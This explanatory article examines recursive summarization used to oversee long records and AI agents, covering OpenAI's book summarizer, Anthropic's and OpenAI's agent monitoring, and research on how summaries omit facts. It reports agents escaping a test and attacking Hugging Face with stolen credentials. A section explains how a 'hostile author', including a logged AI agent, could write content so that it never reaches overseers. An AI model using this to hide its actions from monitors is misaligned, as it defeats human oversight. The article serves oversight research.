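# Hiding content from overseers who read only recursive summaries

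## What does an overseer see when a long record is summarized in stages?

Recursive summarization condenses a text too long to read or process in one go. A program cuts the text into pieces, a person or an AI model summarizes each piece, and the process repeats on the summaries until about a page remains. AI developers have used the method on whole books and, more recently, to supervise AI systems and their users, who produce far more text than a safety team can read. The *overseer*, meaning the person or AI system that judges the record, works from the summaries produced in the last stages. The overseer therefore doesn't consider anything left out at an earlier stage, unless something prompts a return to the original text.

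An investigation from the summer of 2026 shows how long such records can be. AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) had escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers, working for or with the nonprofit evaluator METR, spent six days on OpenAI's premises to work out what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimates that the transcripts alone are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. At 12 hours per novel, one person would need 120,000 hours to read them, or about sixty years of full-time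 work.

The investigators gave the reading to AI analysts, which often ran large nested trees of further AI analysts. The analysts' reports came to well over a thousand pages. METR acknowledged deferring substantially to the analysts and worried that they were too charitable to the agents. For example, one analyst's write-up of an agent using stolen credentials never made clear that the act was malicious. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the reports often missed key details and that a single analyst could take in only a tiny fraction of the data. METR's analysts looked for patterns as well as summarizing, so the arrangement was looser than the ones described below, but the humans at the top were in much the same position.

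### Chunks, merges and trees

A language model processes text in *tokens*, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Its *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. The GPT-3 models that OpenAI used to summarize books in 2021 had a window of 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words. Current windows are far larger, but a record like METR's is still too long to fit in them.

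The model has to read a text longer than its context window in *chunks*, each short enough to summarize in one go. The summary of a single chunk is a *leaf summary*. A *merge* combines several summaries into one shorter summary, and merges can feed further merges. The whole structure, from the chunks at the bottom to the single final summary at the top, is a *summary tree*. Only leaf summaries draw directly on the original text. Merges use only the summaries below them, so a fact missing from its leaf summary cannot reappear higher up unless another chunk repeats it. What each step keeps depends on *salience*, which is how important a passage looks to the summarizer at that point.

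A summary can be faithful without being complete. It is *faithful* if the source supports everything in it, and *complete* if it leaves out nothing important for its purpose. If a ship's log records that the crew tested the bilge pump on Monday and that the pump failed, the summary "The crew tested the pump on Monday and it passed" is unfaithful. "The crew tested the pump on Monday" is faithful, but it is incomplete for a safety inspector, who needs to know that the pump failed.

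The second failing is harder for an overseer to catch. They can test faithfulness by checking each sentence of the summary against the source. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so finding it means reading the source, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary. Completeness also depends on what the summary is for. The shorter sentence about the pump might be enough in an account of how the crew spent its week.

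### OpenAI's book summarizer

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize entire novels. Theirs is the best-documented summary tree, and its design is simple, though its models are weak by current standards.

The model summarizes a text directly if it is short enough. Otherwise, a program splits the text into parts of similar length and applies the same rule to each part. The program, not a model, chooses where to cut. It aims for natural breaks such as chapter boundaries or blank lines, but its choices are partly random, so the same book can be split in different ways. Moving the boundaries changed the summaries significantly, even with everything else held constant.

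A chunk from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone. Wu and colleagues therefore gave the model each chunk along with summaries of earlier passages from the same level of the tree, as many as would fit in the window. A model summarizing pages 5 and 6 would receive the text of those pages plus the end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. The team also tried supplying the earlier text itself, but this did worse because too little of it fit in the small window. So even at the bottom of the tree, where the summarizer receives the original text of its own chunk, it receives the earlier story only as summaries.

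One model wrote the summaries at all levels. The team had begun with separate models for leaf summaries and first merges but found that a single model performed better. This was possible because every task in the tree is to turn some text, either book prose or a string of summaries, into a shorter text.

In training, the model first learned to imitate summaries written by paid labelers. It then produced pairs of summaries of the same input, and labelers picked the better one. A separate reward model learned from these choices to score each summary, so that the difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarizer toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model trained by imitation. Labelers were instructed to judge summaries mainly on coverage, accuracy and coherence. Coverage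 and accuracy correspond closely to completeness and faithfulness. Labelers also had to take length into account by judging how well each summary used its words.

At every level, labelers compared a summary only with the text that had gone into that step, a practice called *local evaluation*. They checked a merged summary against the summaries it combined, not against the part of the book those summaries covered. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory, but did not because of the short context window and the extra work for labelers. Training also rewarded each step separately, so the model received no penalty for a leaf summary that dropped a detail needed twenty chapters later.

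The team's final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labelers read each full book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's on a seven-point scale. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too, but the model's average was well below the human average. Scores for whole books were also significantly lower than scores for any single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues expected this, since errors from every level accumulate in the final summary. Each step can therefore seem acceptable to a judge who sees only that step's input, even when the final summary disappoints someone who has read the book.

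Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* was among the 40, and its published summaries show what a reader of only the top-level summary would have learned and missed. The best one from the reinforcement-trained model covers the 2008 victory, the health care law and the bin Laden raid, but omits Obama's childhood, marriage and years in the Senate, which take up most of the human summary. The best one from the model trained only by imitation omits the health care law and the raid but devotes two of its few sentences to a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, though nobody designed the tree to make that selection.

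### Three hundred to one

Wu and colleagues report that an average book was split into about 200 chunks of about 600 tokens each. Leaf summaries could be up to 128 tokens long. The first round of merges combined 10 to 13 leaf summaries at a time into summaries of up to 192 tokens. Later merges combined up to eight summaries at a time into summaries of up to 384 tokens. The number of second merges in the table follows from those group sizes.

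| Level | Number of texts | Tokens in each | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks of the book | about 200 | about 600 | 120,000 |
| Leaf summaries | about 200 | at most 128 | at most 25,600 |
| First merges | about 20 | at most 192 | at most 3,840 |
| Second merges | about 3 | at most 384 | at most 1,152 |
| Final summary | 1 | at most 384 | at most 384 |

Each step shortens the text only moderately, but the reductions multiply. With every summary at its limit, the text shrinks by a factor of about 4.7 at the leaves, then 6.7, 3.3 and 3, so 120,000 tokens end up as 384, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1. In practice, summaries at the upper levels tended to be closer to 192 tokens than to 384, which would make the ratio about 600 to 1. Even at 300 to 1, the final summary has on average fewer than two tokens for each 600-token chunk, hardly more than a word, so most chunks must leave no trace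 in it.

The result is similar for a shorter text. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* describes how the same system summarized *Romeo and Juliet*. The system reduced the play's 25,433 words to 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then to 7 summaries totaling 692 words, and finally to one summary of 116 words, about 1/220 of the play's length.

The length of the final summary hardly depends on the length of the record, so a longer record is compressed more, though its final summary looks the same. If a tree built over a record of 10,000 novels, the size of METR's, again ended with 384 tokens, the compression ratio would be about 3 million to 1. Since each step shrinks the text some five- to tenfold, this would take only four to six more levels than one novel needs, but each passage's share of the final summary would be 10,000 times smaller.

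### Why novels were a trial of oversight

OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented the project as a test of ways to supervise models on tasks whose results people find hard or slow to evaluate. Training from human preferences usually requires a person who can tell a good result from a bad one. To judge a summary of a whole book, that person has to read the book. Wu and colleagues' labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book, plus more than an hour to write a summary. Reading the input of a single summarization step and comparing summaries of it took minutes. The team estimated that a whole-book example would have cost over 50 times as much to collect as a single-step example.

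Recursive summarization was meant to let humans supervise a whole task by supervising its parts, reading the model's own lower-level summaries in place of the full text. It could in principle extend to tasks that no human could evaluate directly, such as summarizing an entire field of research. An overseer who doubts a claim in the final summary can also trace it back through the intermediate summaries to the passage it came from.

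Novels were also a useful test because they are long enough that supervision by parts saves a lot of time, but short enough that a determined person can still read a whole one and check whether it worked. All the results above rest on labelers who had read the full novels. An overseer facing 1,300 transcripts of several million tokens has no one who has read them all, and would see the final summary without the score of 3 or 4 that a full reader might have given it.

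### Anthropic's monitoring of computer use

By 2025 Anthropic was using summaries of summaries to watch for misuse of a feature, released in October 2024, that let its model Claude operate a computer by clicking and typing. Some misuse of this feature is visible only across many requests. A request to click a button on a website may come from a developer testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and the request alone doesn't show which. Monitoring usually relies on classifiers, small models that score each exchange for harmfulness, but scoring ten thousand clicks separately reveals little about the pattern they form. Classifiers are also trained on known kinds of harm, and Anthropic expected some that it had not thought of.

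*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes the company's answer, a two-level summary tree. At the first level, a model condenses one interaction (everything that went into Claude and everything that came out) into an *interaction summary* with a set structure, which covers what the user intended, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, and its summary has a few hundred, so this step can shrink the record about a thousandfold, more than all the levels of the book tree combined.

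At the second level, the model receives up to hundreds of interaction summaries, typically all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. It breaks the user's activity down by type, analyzes possible harms and cites representative interactions so that a human can look up the evidence for a claim. The model also assigns a tier of harm, using definitions and examples in its instructions, and reviewers use the tiers to decide which cases to look at first. The model is also told to report anything plainly harmful that the definitions don't cover, which is how the system flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives.

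Anthropic's summarizer is instructed to write for a reader who is looking for harm. This is a narrower job than guessing what a general reader would find important in a book, and it should help make the summaries complete. Members of the company's Safeguards team, which enforces the rules on use, compared summaries of interactions with the originals and rated each summary for accuracy and completeness on a scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No". They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding about harm.

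These figures are good, but their scope is limited. The sample was a varied selection of computer use interactions, some from real customers and some from Anthropic's red-teamers, staff who try to misuse a product to find its weaknesses. For accuracy, "Mostly" was a passing grade, and it allowed minor deficiencies. The figures also apply only to the first level of summaries. If 2% of interaction summaries miss something that matters, a usage summary built from 300 of them draws on about six with such gaps, and whether those gaps are harmless depends on whether they occur at random.

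Sumers and colleagues acknowledged that usage summaries were harder to grade because they contain broad inferences about what a user is doing. The team validated them in the course of its work. A reviewer read the usage summary and, if it seemed to indicate a violation, went on to read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team found the summaries highly reliable in practice, then measured how well the assigned harm tiers agreed with the reviewers' conclusions. This check was weak for users whose usage summaries looked innocent, because the reviewer's conclusion came from the summary alone. An omission that made a summary look innocent would have made the harm tier and the reviewer's conclusion agree, which would have counted in the system's favor.

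### What AI companies described in 2026

There is much more text to monitor now than there was then, and much of it comes from AI agents working inside the companies that build them. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, in September 2026 Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time and used 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring, depending on the task.

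OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in late October 2026, is the most detailed public account of such monitoring. It describes four automated layers backed by human responders, and the lower layers examine the agents' actual activity instead of summaries. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes of the model's internal activity first screen most traffic. An AI reviewer then examines an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events, and for sensitive work a further stage compares the transcripts with outside evidence such as network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

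One of the two places where summaries come into this design is the agent's own memory. When an agent's working history outgrows its context window, the agent replaces it with a summary and continues. This step is called *compaction*. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the AI reviewer works with the same context that the agent had when it acted. After a compaction, that context would hold a summary in place of the earlier work. This is presumably why OpenAI runs the reviewer at every compaction as well as at the end of every turn in its most advanced training runs and in internal use of its coding agent Codex. The investigating agent can go back through the agent's full history.

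The other place is the top, where NDTV Profit describes reviewers who compare reports across cases to find serious failures and recurring patterns. These reviewers work from what the stages below wrote down. On its alignment blog, OpenAI also describes AI reviewers that diagnose failures across millions of conversations, explaining each one and quoting the evidence for it. Like the citations in Anthropic's usage summaries, the quotations let a person check a failure that a reviewer reported, but they don't help the person find one that the reviewer left out.

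Some of the record never reaches a reviewer. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic checks the transcripts of its internal agents after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they watch, and for part of the traffic it checks only a 0.2% sample. Even a perfect summarizer would not help an overseer see what is in the transcripts outside that sample.

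### Loss that happens and loss that an author uses

The *author* of a record is whoever produced it, whether a person, a company or an AI system. In most of the cases so far, the author had no stake in what the summarizer kept. The novelists of 2020 were not writing for GPT-3, and Laura displaced the Affordable Care Act through an accident of the method. Such accidents can be frequent and serious, and Wu and colleagues expected them to happen systematically with *diffuse content*, which is spread over many chunks in portions that each look too minor to keep. But because these accidents don't depend on what anyone wants, an average is a fair way to describe them.

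A *hostile author* wants some content to stay in the record without reaching the overseer. Examples are an embezzler who must file accounts and an AI agent whose every action is logged. Such an author can't leave the content out, because they need to take the logged action or are obliged to disclose it, but they can choose how and where it appears. A low average omission rate therefore doesn't protect the overseer. Suppose a summarizer always keeps 98 of a hundred equally common kinds of passage and always drops the other two. It will score 98% for completeness in any test on ordinary records, but an author who knows which two kinds it drops, and can write in either of them, can keep content out of the summary every time.

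Now suppose that the same summarizer has a 2% chance of dropping any passage, whatever its kind. The test still gives 98%, but the author's knowledge of the summarizer is no help, because every way of writing is equally likely to survive. Real summarizers lie somewhere between these two cases, and an average cannot show where. Sumers and colleagues kept the exact instructions to their summarizer unpublished to reduce the risk of attacks on it, so they evidently did not assume that its omissions were random. Their 98% includes interactions from red-teamers who set out to misuse Claude, but they report no trial in which anyone tried to write something the summary would leave out.

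## Why do some facts fail to reach the final summary?

A summary three hundred times shorter than its source has to leave out nearly everything, and most of that should be left out. But the method also tends to lose facts that an overseer would want. Wu and colleagues describe several kinds that they found in novels in the limitations section of their paper, and later work on product reviews, public debates and company filings adds others. Whether such a fact survives depends on how it appears in the text as well as on how much it matters.

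### Small signs in many chunks

Wu and colleagues illustrate diffuse content with a novel in which love or resentment builds up through small details. No chapter summary mentions these details, even though the feeling may be a major theme.

Suppose a summarizer scores every passage from 0 to 10 for salience and keeps whatever scores 5 or more. In forty of a novel's 200 chunks, a wife shows a small sign of resentment toward her husband, such as a late reply or a joke with an edge. Each sign scores 2, so none of the forty leaf summaries mentions one. In another chunk, a barn burns down. The fire scores 9, enters its leaf summary and may reach the final summary. Someone who had read the whole book might add up the signs and give the resentment 80 points against the fire's 9, but no step in the tree does that addition. The merges receive leaf summaries that omit the resentment, and the earlier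 context that accompanies each chunk consists of summaries that omit it too. The summarizer therefore has no more reason to keep the fortieth sign than the first.

Real summarizers have no fixed cut-off, so the late reply might make it into the summary of a dull chapter. Chunk size matters too. If the chunks were three times as long, each might hold three signs with a combined score of 6, enough to pass if the summarizer recognized that they belonged together. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned where to divide the text might solve some of their problems, but they doubted it would solve this one.

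Labelers were also instructed to penalize a summary for "gratuitously including small details", which made small signs less likely to survive. They were to prefer larger arcs and themes to lists of events, but mainly at the higher levels of the tree, where the details that reveal an arc were often already gone. Consistent with these instructions, labelers complained that many summaries offered disjointed, unimportant pieces and missed the essence of the story. They also found the model poor at judging characters' mental states and at condensing a long chain of events into one. One summary of *A Promised Land* never mentioned Obama's presidency.

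### Facts that matter only in hindsight

Early in *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, a boot disappears from Sir Henry Baskerville's hotel room. Much later, the reader learns that the thief wanted it to train a hound to hunt Sir Henry by his scent. Yun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the boot as an example of foreshadowing in *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation*. They collected many such cases, and one condition was that a reader could recognize the early passage as foreshadowing only after seeing how it turned out. When a summarizer reaches the hotel chapter, the missing boot looks like a petty theft. The summarizer can't recognize the foreshadowing because it receives summaries of what came before but nothing of what comes after.

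Yun and colleagues took their cases from summaries written by people, so a human writer had already included the boot in a summary, presumably because the writer knew the ending and could go back to add it.

Mystery novels are also easier to summarize accurately than most records. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) explains that their clues are scattered through the story and that the resolution typically connects each one to the crime. The boot is therefore mentioned again in a late chunk, in a scene that no summarizer would skip. An expense ledger or an AI agent's log has no resolution that connects its entries. If a payment in March matters only because of a contract in October, and neither entry refers to the other, a summarizer can drop both as routine.

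An experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that which facts survive depends heavily on what the summarizer is told to look for. They added a question about the story to the instructions at every step of the tree, so that the model could answer it or keep whatever was relevant. In a sample of 100 questions about books and film scripts, the final text correctly answered 29, compared with 10 for ordinary final summaries of the same stories. The extra facts were already in the stories, and they reached the top of the tree once the instructions included the question. But the method requires a full new run for each question, and an overseer who doesn't suspect anything about the boot won't ask about it.

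### Words that need distant context

In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the chunk alone does not, and Wu and colleagues' model summarized it as a request for "her hand in marriage". A merge might easily drop one dance among many in a Jane Austen novel, but it should keep a marriage proposal, so a misreading can travel further up the tree of summaries than the correct reading would have.

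The most common and serious problem labelers reported was that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. Pronouns and long dialogues made this worse, since "he" in one chunk may refer to someone last named in the previous chunk. Flashbacks and scene changes also caused trouble. Occasionally the model quoted a line that misrepresented its speaker, such as one from a character pretending to be someone else.

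Newer models can read far more at once, but facts can still be lost whenever a program has to split a text into chunks. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 817 questions about documents averaging 121 pages, which the model read as images. It scored 0.204 when it received a whole document in one request and 0.193 when it worked through chunks and then combined the results. The score did not rise even though chunking avoided the shrinking of page images that occurs in very large requests. The study explains that many questions needed context from more than one chunk, and that the combining step could not recover evidence the model had not extracted from any chunk.

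Splitting a text can also help. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by dependence between chunks from errors made in combining partial results. When chunks depended little on one another, splitting reduced the confusion that long inputs cause, and weak models working on chunks often beat a strong model that read everything at once. A summary tree should therefore do much better on a file of unrelated customer complaints than on a long negotiation in which each letter replies to the one before.

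### Claims that lose their qualifiers

A qualifier, such as "in adults under 50", "before tax" or "if the supplier delivers", limits a claim. Because it doesn't describe an event and is meaningless without the claim, a summarizer that ranks facts one by one tends to keep the claim and cut the qualifier.

Suppose a ship's log records that the bilge pump passed its test at half the rated pressure. The leaf summary shortens this to "The bilge pump passed its test". A merge combines it with similar sentences into "All pumps passed their tests", and the final summary reads "The pumping equipment is in working order". Each step stays close to its input, but the last sentence implies that the bilge pump works at full pressure, which nobody tested.

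In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that compressed company filings tended to keep the headline results but lose the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. They call this *decontextualization*. In one respect it is worse than losing the whole fact, because an overseer who reads nothing about a pump may wonder about it, while one who reads that it passed a test will probably consider the matter settled.

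### Merges that favor the majority

When the texts being merged disagree, the summary can include the disagreement or obscure it. Research on opinion summaries shows that models tend to strengthen the common view and weaken the rare one.

*Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared the sentiment of summaries with that of their sources, using Amazon products with up to 100 customer reviews each. A classifier scored every sentence from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A summary's mean score differed from the reviews' mean by an average of 0.14 for professional reviewers, 0.17 for GPT-4 and 0.29 for CopyCat, an older summarizer whose output was usually too positive. For sets of news articles with different political leanings, scored from liberal to conservative, the average difference was 0.15 for human writers and 0.21 for GPT-4. These figures count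 errors in both directions, so they don't measure exaggeration alone, but the paper's plots show that summaries of one-sided reviews tended to be even more one-sided.

In one example from Lei and colleagues, a model trained in the usual way, on human-written summaries, summarized reviews of a hiking boot. Its summary praised the boot's waterproofing, arch support and fit, and included no complaints. After the researchers trained the model further to match the balance of praise and criticism in the reviews, its summary included reports of blisters after a few months of use. They suspect that the usual training causes the bias toward praise, because most of the reviews in it are positive.

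Stronger models convey disagreement between sources more clearly. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) had several models merge critics' reviews of films. For about 40% of the films in the dataset, critics directly opposed one another on at least one aspect, such as plot or pacing. GPT-4.1 then rated each summary from 1 to 10 on how clearly it showed the disagreements. GPT-5 averaged 6.7 and the mid-sized Qwen3-14B 6.4, while two small Llama models averaged 3.3 and 1.2. Some of the Llama summaries were incomplete or garbled, so part of their low score reflects generally bad writing.

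Aghaebe and colleagues also tried computing the balance of opinion from each critic's verdict on seven aspects of the film, then leaving only the wording to the model. With this method the two Llama models scored 6.8 and 6.4, so their main weakness had evidently been in combining the opinions.

Even capable models show some of the bias. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected opinions from 1,000 Americans on each of two questions, about tariffs and how AI changes life, and asked them whether they thought most of the country disagreed with them. Eighteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized the answers. A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person. Every model represented people who considered themselves a minority less well than others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on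 AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance doesn't explain the bias, though it is small for a single summary.

A tree can multiply a small bias. *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes the exaggeration with a simple formula. If a share *q* of the input holds the majority view, the share *q′* in the summary satisfies

*q′* / (1 − *q′*) = (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*a*, with *a* greater than 1.

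Each summary raises the odds of the majority view to the power *a*. Suppose that *a* is 1.5 and that 80% of reviewers like a boot, so the odds are 4 to 1. One summary turns this into 8 to 1, a second into about 23 to 1 and a third into about 108 to 1. The critics' share falls from 20% to 11%, then 4%, then 1%. The value 1.5 is made up, but any value above 1 shrinks the critics' share with each summary.

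Whether a minority complaint survives also depends on how it is distributed. Suppose that 40 of 200 reviews mention blisters and that the first step summarizes the reviews in groups of ten. If every group has two such reviews, blisters are a minor point everywhere, and all twenty summaries may omit them. This is another case of diffuse content. If the forty reviews fill four groups, those four summaries will be mostly about blisters, and the complaint will at least reach the next merge.

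Summarizing in stages can sometimes preserve more than a single pass. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarize debates in the European Parliament. Models that received a whole debate at once systematically left out speeches from the middle, and telling them to give all speakers equal attention did not help. The omissions fell significantly when the models first summarized each speech separately, under fixed headings such as issue, position and proposal. Gaps between political parties and between languages remained. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the improvement to splitting the debate at meaningful points, so that each chunk was one complete speech. They cite earlier research in which working in stages improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but made summaries worse in every other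 field tested.

### Why the labelers did not catch these losses

In local evaluation, OpenAI's labelers saw only a summary's direct input, so they could not detect most of the losses described above. A labeler who has read only the hotel chapter has no more information about the boot than the model had. At a merge, the labeler reads summaries that never mention the wife's resentment and has no reason to mark down the merged summary for omitting it.

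Local evaluation even rewards a model for passing on errors that it might have been able to fix. Once a leaf summary reports a dance as a marriage proposal, a merge that repeats the error is accurate by the labeler's standard, while a merge that corrected it would contradict its input and deserve a lower mark. The model remembered a good deal about famous books, so it may have known enough to make such a correction. When the team gave it a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still wrote "Voldemort".

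Training did not make up for this, because it rewarded each step separately. The labelers' judgments of merges also became less reliable when they found the summaries being merged incoherent, as they agreed with one another less in those cases.

The team would have preferred to let labelers consult the book, but that would also have complicated its software. An appendix to the paper describes how it might have worked. The task of a merge covering chapters 1 to 5 would be to summarize those chapters, and the lower summaries would only be help from an assistant model. Ideally, the model could also answer labelers' questions about the book. The reward at the top would then measure how well the summary represents the book itself. The team thought this might have reduced the build-up of errors. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) later applied a related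 idea by giving merges relevant passages from the source.

Wu and colleagues' suggestion would probably help more with errors than with omissions. If one summary describes a proposal and the next describes a dance, the inconsistency gives a labeler a reason to open the book. But forty leaf summaries can all leave out the resentment and still be consistent, so the labeler has no similar reason to check.

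### Loss over several steps

Wu and colleagues' trees usually took four steps to get from the book to the final summary. If a fact has an 80% chance of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of reaching the final summary. Real steps are not independent, because whatever led a model to keep a fact at one step will probably lead it to keep the fact at the next. Suppose that half of all facts always survive and the other half have a 60% chance at each step. The first step still keeps 80% on average, but 56% of the facts now reach the final summary, including all of the first half and only 13% of the second. Dependence can also increase losses. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a paper on AI agents' memory, predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rounds, because an early mistake influences what later summaries draw on. *KV-LTM* (2026)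 cites an audit that measured losses of a similar size, in which three rounds of compaction lost 54% of a project's constraints, equivalent to about 77% survival per round.

Repeated rewriting can distort facts even when nobody asks for a shorter text. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news item began with a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus received a $50,000 fine because of a large rock. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock that caused an explosion.

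To measure accuracy, Mohamed and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each result into single statements and check them against the original. Accuracy fell slowly when a model translated through French, but several times faster through Thai. In the hardest chain, which mixed two models and four foreign languages, only about 5% of the statements were correct after ten rounds, or fifty translations. Accuracy also fell when models were told to rephrase English texts while preserving the full meaning.

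Stricter instructions reduced the damage, and so did a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a temperature near zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and almost none after that, apparently because the text had reached a form the model could reproduce repeatedly. A summary tree can't stabilize this way, because every merge has to shorten the text and so leave something else out.

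## How often do summaries omit or distort what matters?

Counting the errors in a book summary takes someone who has read the book, so for *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) kept costs down by hiring 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure. The 26 novels averaged 121,000 tokens and came out in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. Five models of the time summarized each novel with a summary tree, and the final summaries were about 600 tokens long, or 1/200 the length of the novels. GPT-4 broke the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers, who had the text of the novel at hand, rated each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify.

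| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Claims rated faithful | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |

Claude 3 Opus made about 23 claims per summary, of which about two were less than fully faithful. Mixtral, an open model, made 27 or 28, of which eight or nine were less than fully faithful. Only five summaries in the collection had no such claims. Claude may have done better partly because its chunks were long enough to hold most of the novels whole, so it rarely had to merge summaries. But GPT-4 Turbo read chunks almost fifty times as long as GPT-4's and was no more faithful.

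The last column counts summaries whose reader complained that something important was missing. These counts are minimums because the readers did not list every omission. Depending on the model, between a third and two thirds of the summaries lacked key events, and all five models often left out important details and themes. Anthropic's reviewers found 98% of their summaries complete enough, but their task was easier because they only had to judge whether a summary included enough to decide about harm.

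Readers rated the same share of claims faithful in GPT-4's and GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, but they found omissions in many more of GPT-4 Turbo's. An overseer therefore can't infer from a high share of faithful claims that little is missing.

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo also gave too much space to the ends of books at the expense of the beginnings. Claude did this in at least 20% of its summaries. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models have trouble with long inputs, because both often received a whole novel at once. Splitting a book into small chunks should reduce this problem, because each part then gets its own leaf summary.

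### Themes survive better than details

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured omissions by level of detail. They used 16 novels, most published after January 2025. GPT-4o extracted more than 22,000 facts from chunks of 4,000 tokens and sorted them into three levels: the theme of the chunk, the points that support it, and specific details. A model then received a whole novel and wrote a summary in response to a question about one chunk.

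Summaries by six models from 2024 included 76% to 95% of the themes, 43% to 64% of the supporting points and only 11% to 38% of the details. Details from the middle of a novel were included least often, and longer summaries did not contain a larger share of the facts than shorter ones.

A good summary drops most details, so the last range is not a failure rate. The omissions still matter to an overseer because evidence of wrongdoing is often a detail, such as an amount, a date or a name. These models also had a question that pointed them to the right part of the book, and they would probably have kept fewer details with only general instructions.

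Deng and colleagues also compared two versions of the model Qwen, one trained to reason step by step. The reasoning version's summaries scored about 13 percentage points higher on faithfulness but 7 points lower on the share of facts they included. So a change that makes summaries more faithful can also make them less complete.

### Checking a claim against a whole book

Human readers cost Kim and colleagues about $40 per summary, too much for routine use, so the team tested whether a model could do the checking. The false claims were hard to refute. For half of them, no passage contradicted the claim outright, so a checker had to combine or interpret passages. One summary, for example, described a mother confronting the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The novel has no such scene, but confirming that requires knowing the whole story.

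The test used 723 claims from seven of the novels, of which 69 were false. A checker that approved everything would be right 90% of the time and useless, so the team reported a separate *F1 score* for the false claims. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of flagged claims that are really false, with recall (*R*), the share of false claims that the checker flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A checker scores high only if it catches most of the false claims and most of the claims it flags are false. The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the full text of the novel, scored 58%. Flagging 40 of the 69 false claims along with 29 true ones, for example, would give that score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 39% with the full text and 25% with five passages found by a search. It scored only 26% with quotations that the human readers had picked as evidence, apparently because short quotations lacked the context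 needed to judge a claim. Even with the full text, neither model caught any of the false claims in Claude's summaries, though there were very few.

Summaries are much easier to check against a shorter source. Deng and colleagues compared automatic verdicts on summary sentences with those of three expert readers. An existing GPT-4o checker given the full novel agreed with the experts 52.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The team's own version, given only the relevant 4,000-token chunk, agreed 91.6% of the time. Paid crowd workers reading the same chunks agreed with the experts 67.8% of the time.

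Checking summaries against the original is unreliable, which is an argument for local evaluation, which compares each summary only with the text it directly summarizes. This check is reliable, but it misses errors that entered lower in the tree because the text it uses for comparison may already be wrong.

Models have improved a great deal since these tests, so a current one would probably check summaries better. Some sentences would still be difficult to check because they have no single right verdict. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) gives a separate label to summary sentences that the source supports on one reading but not on another.

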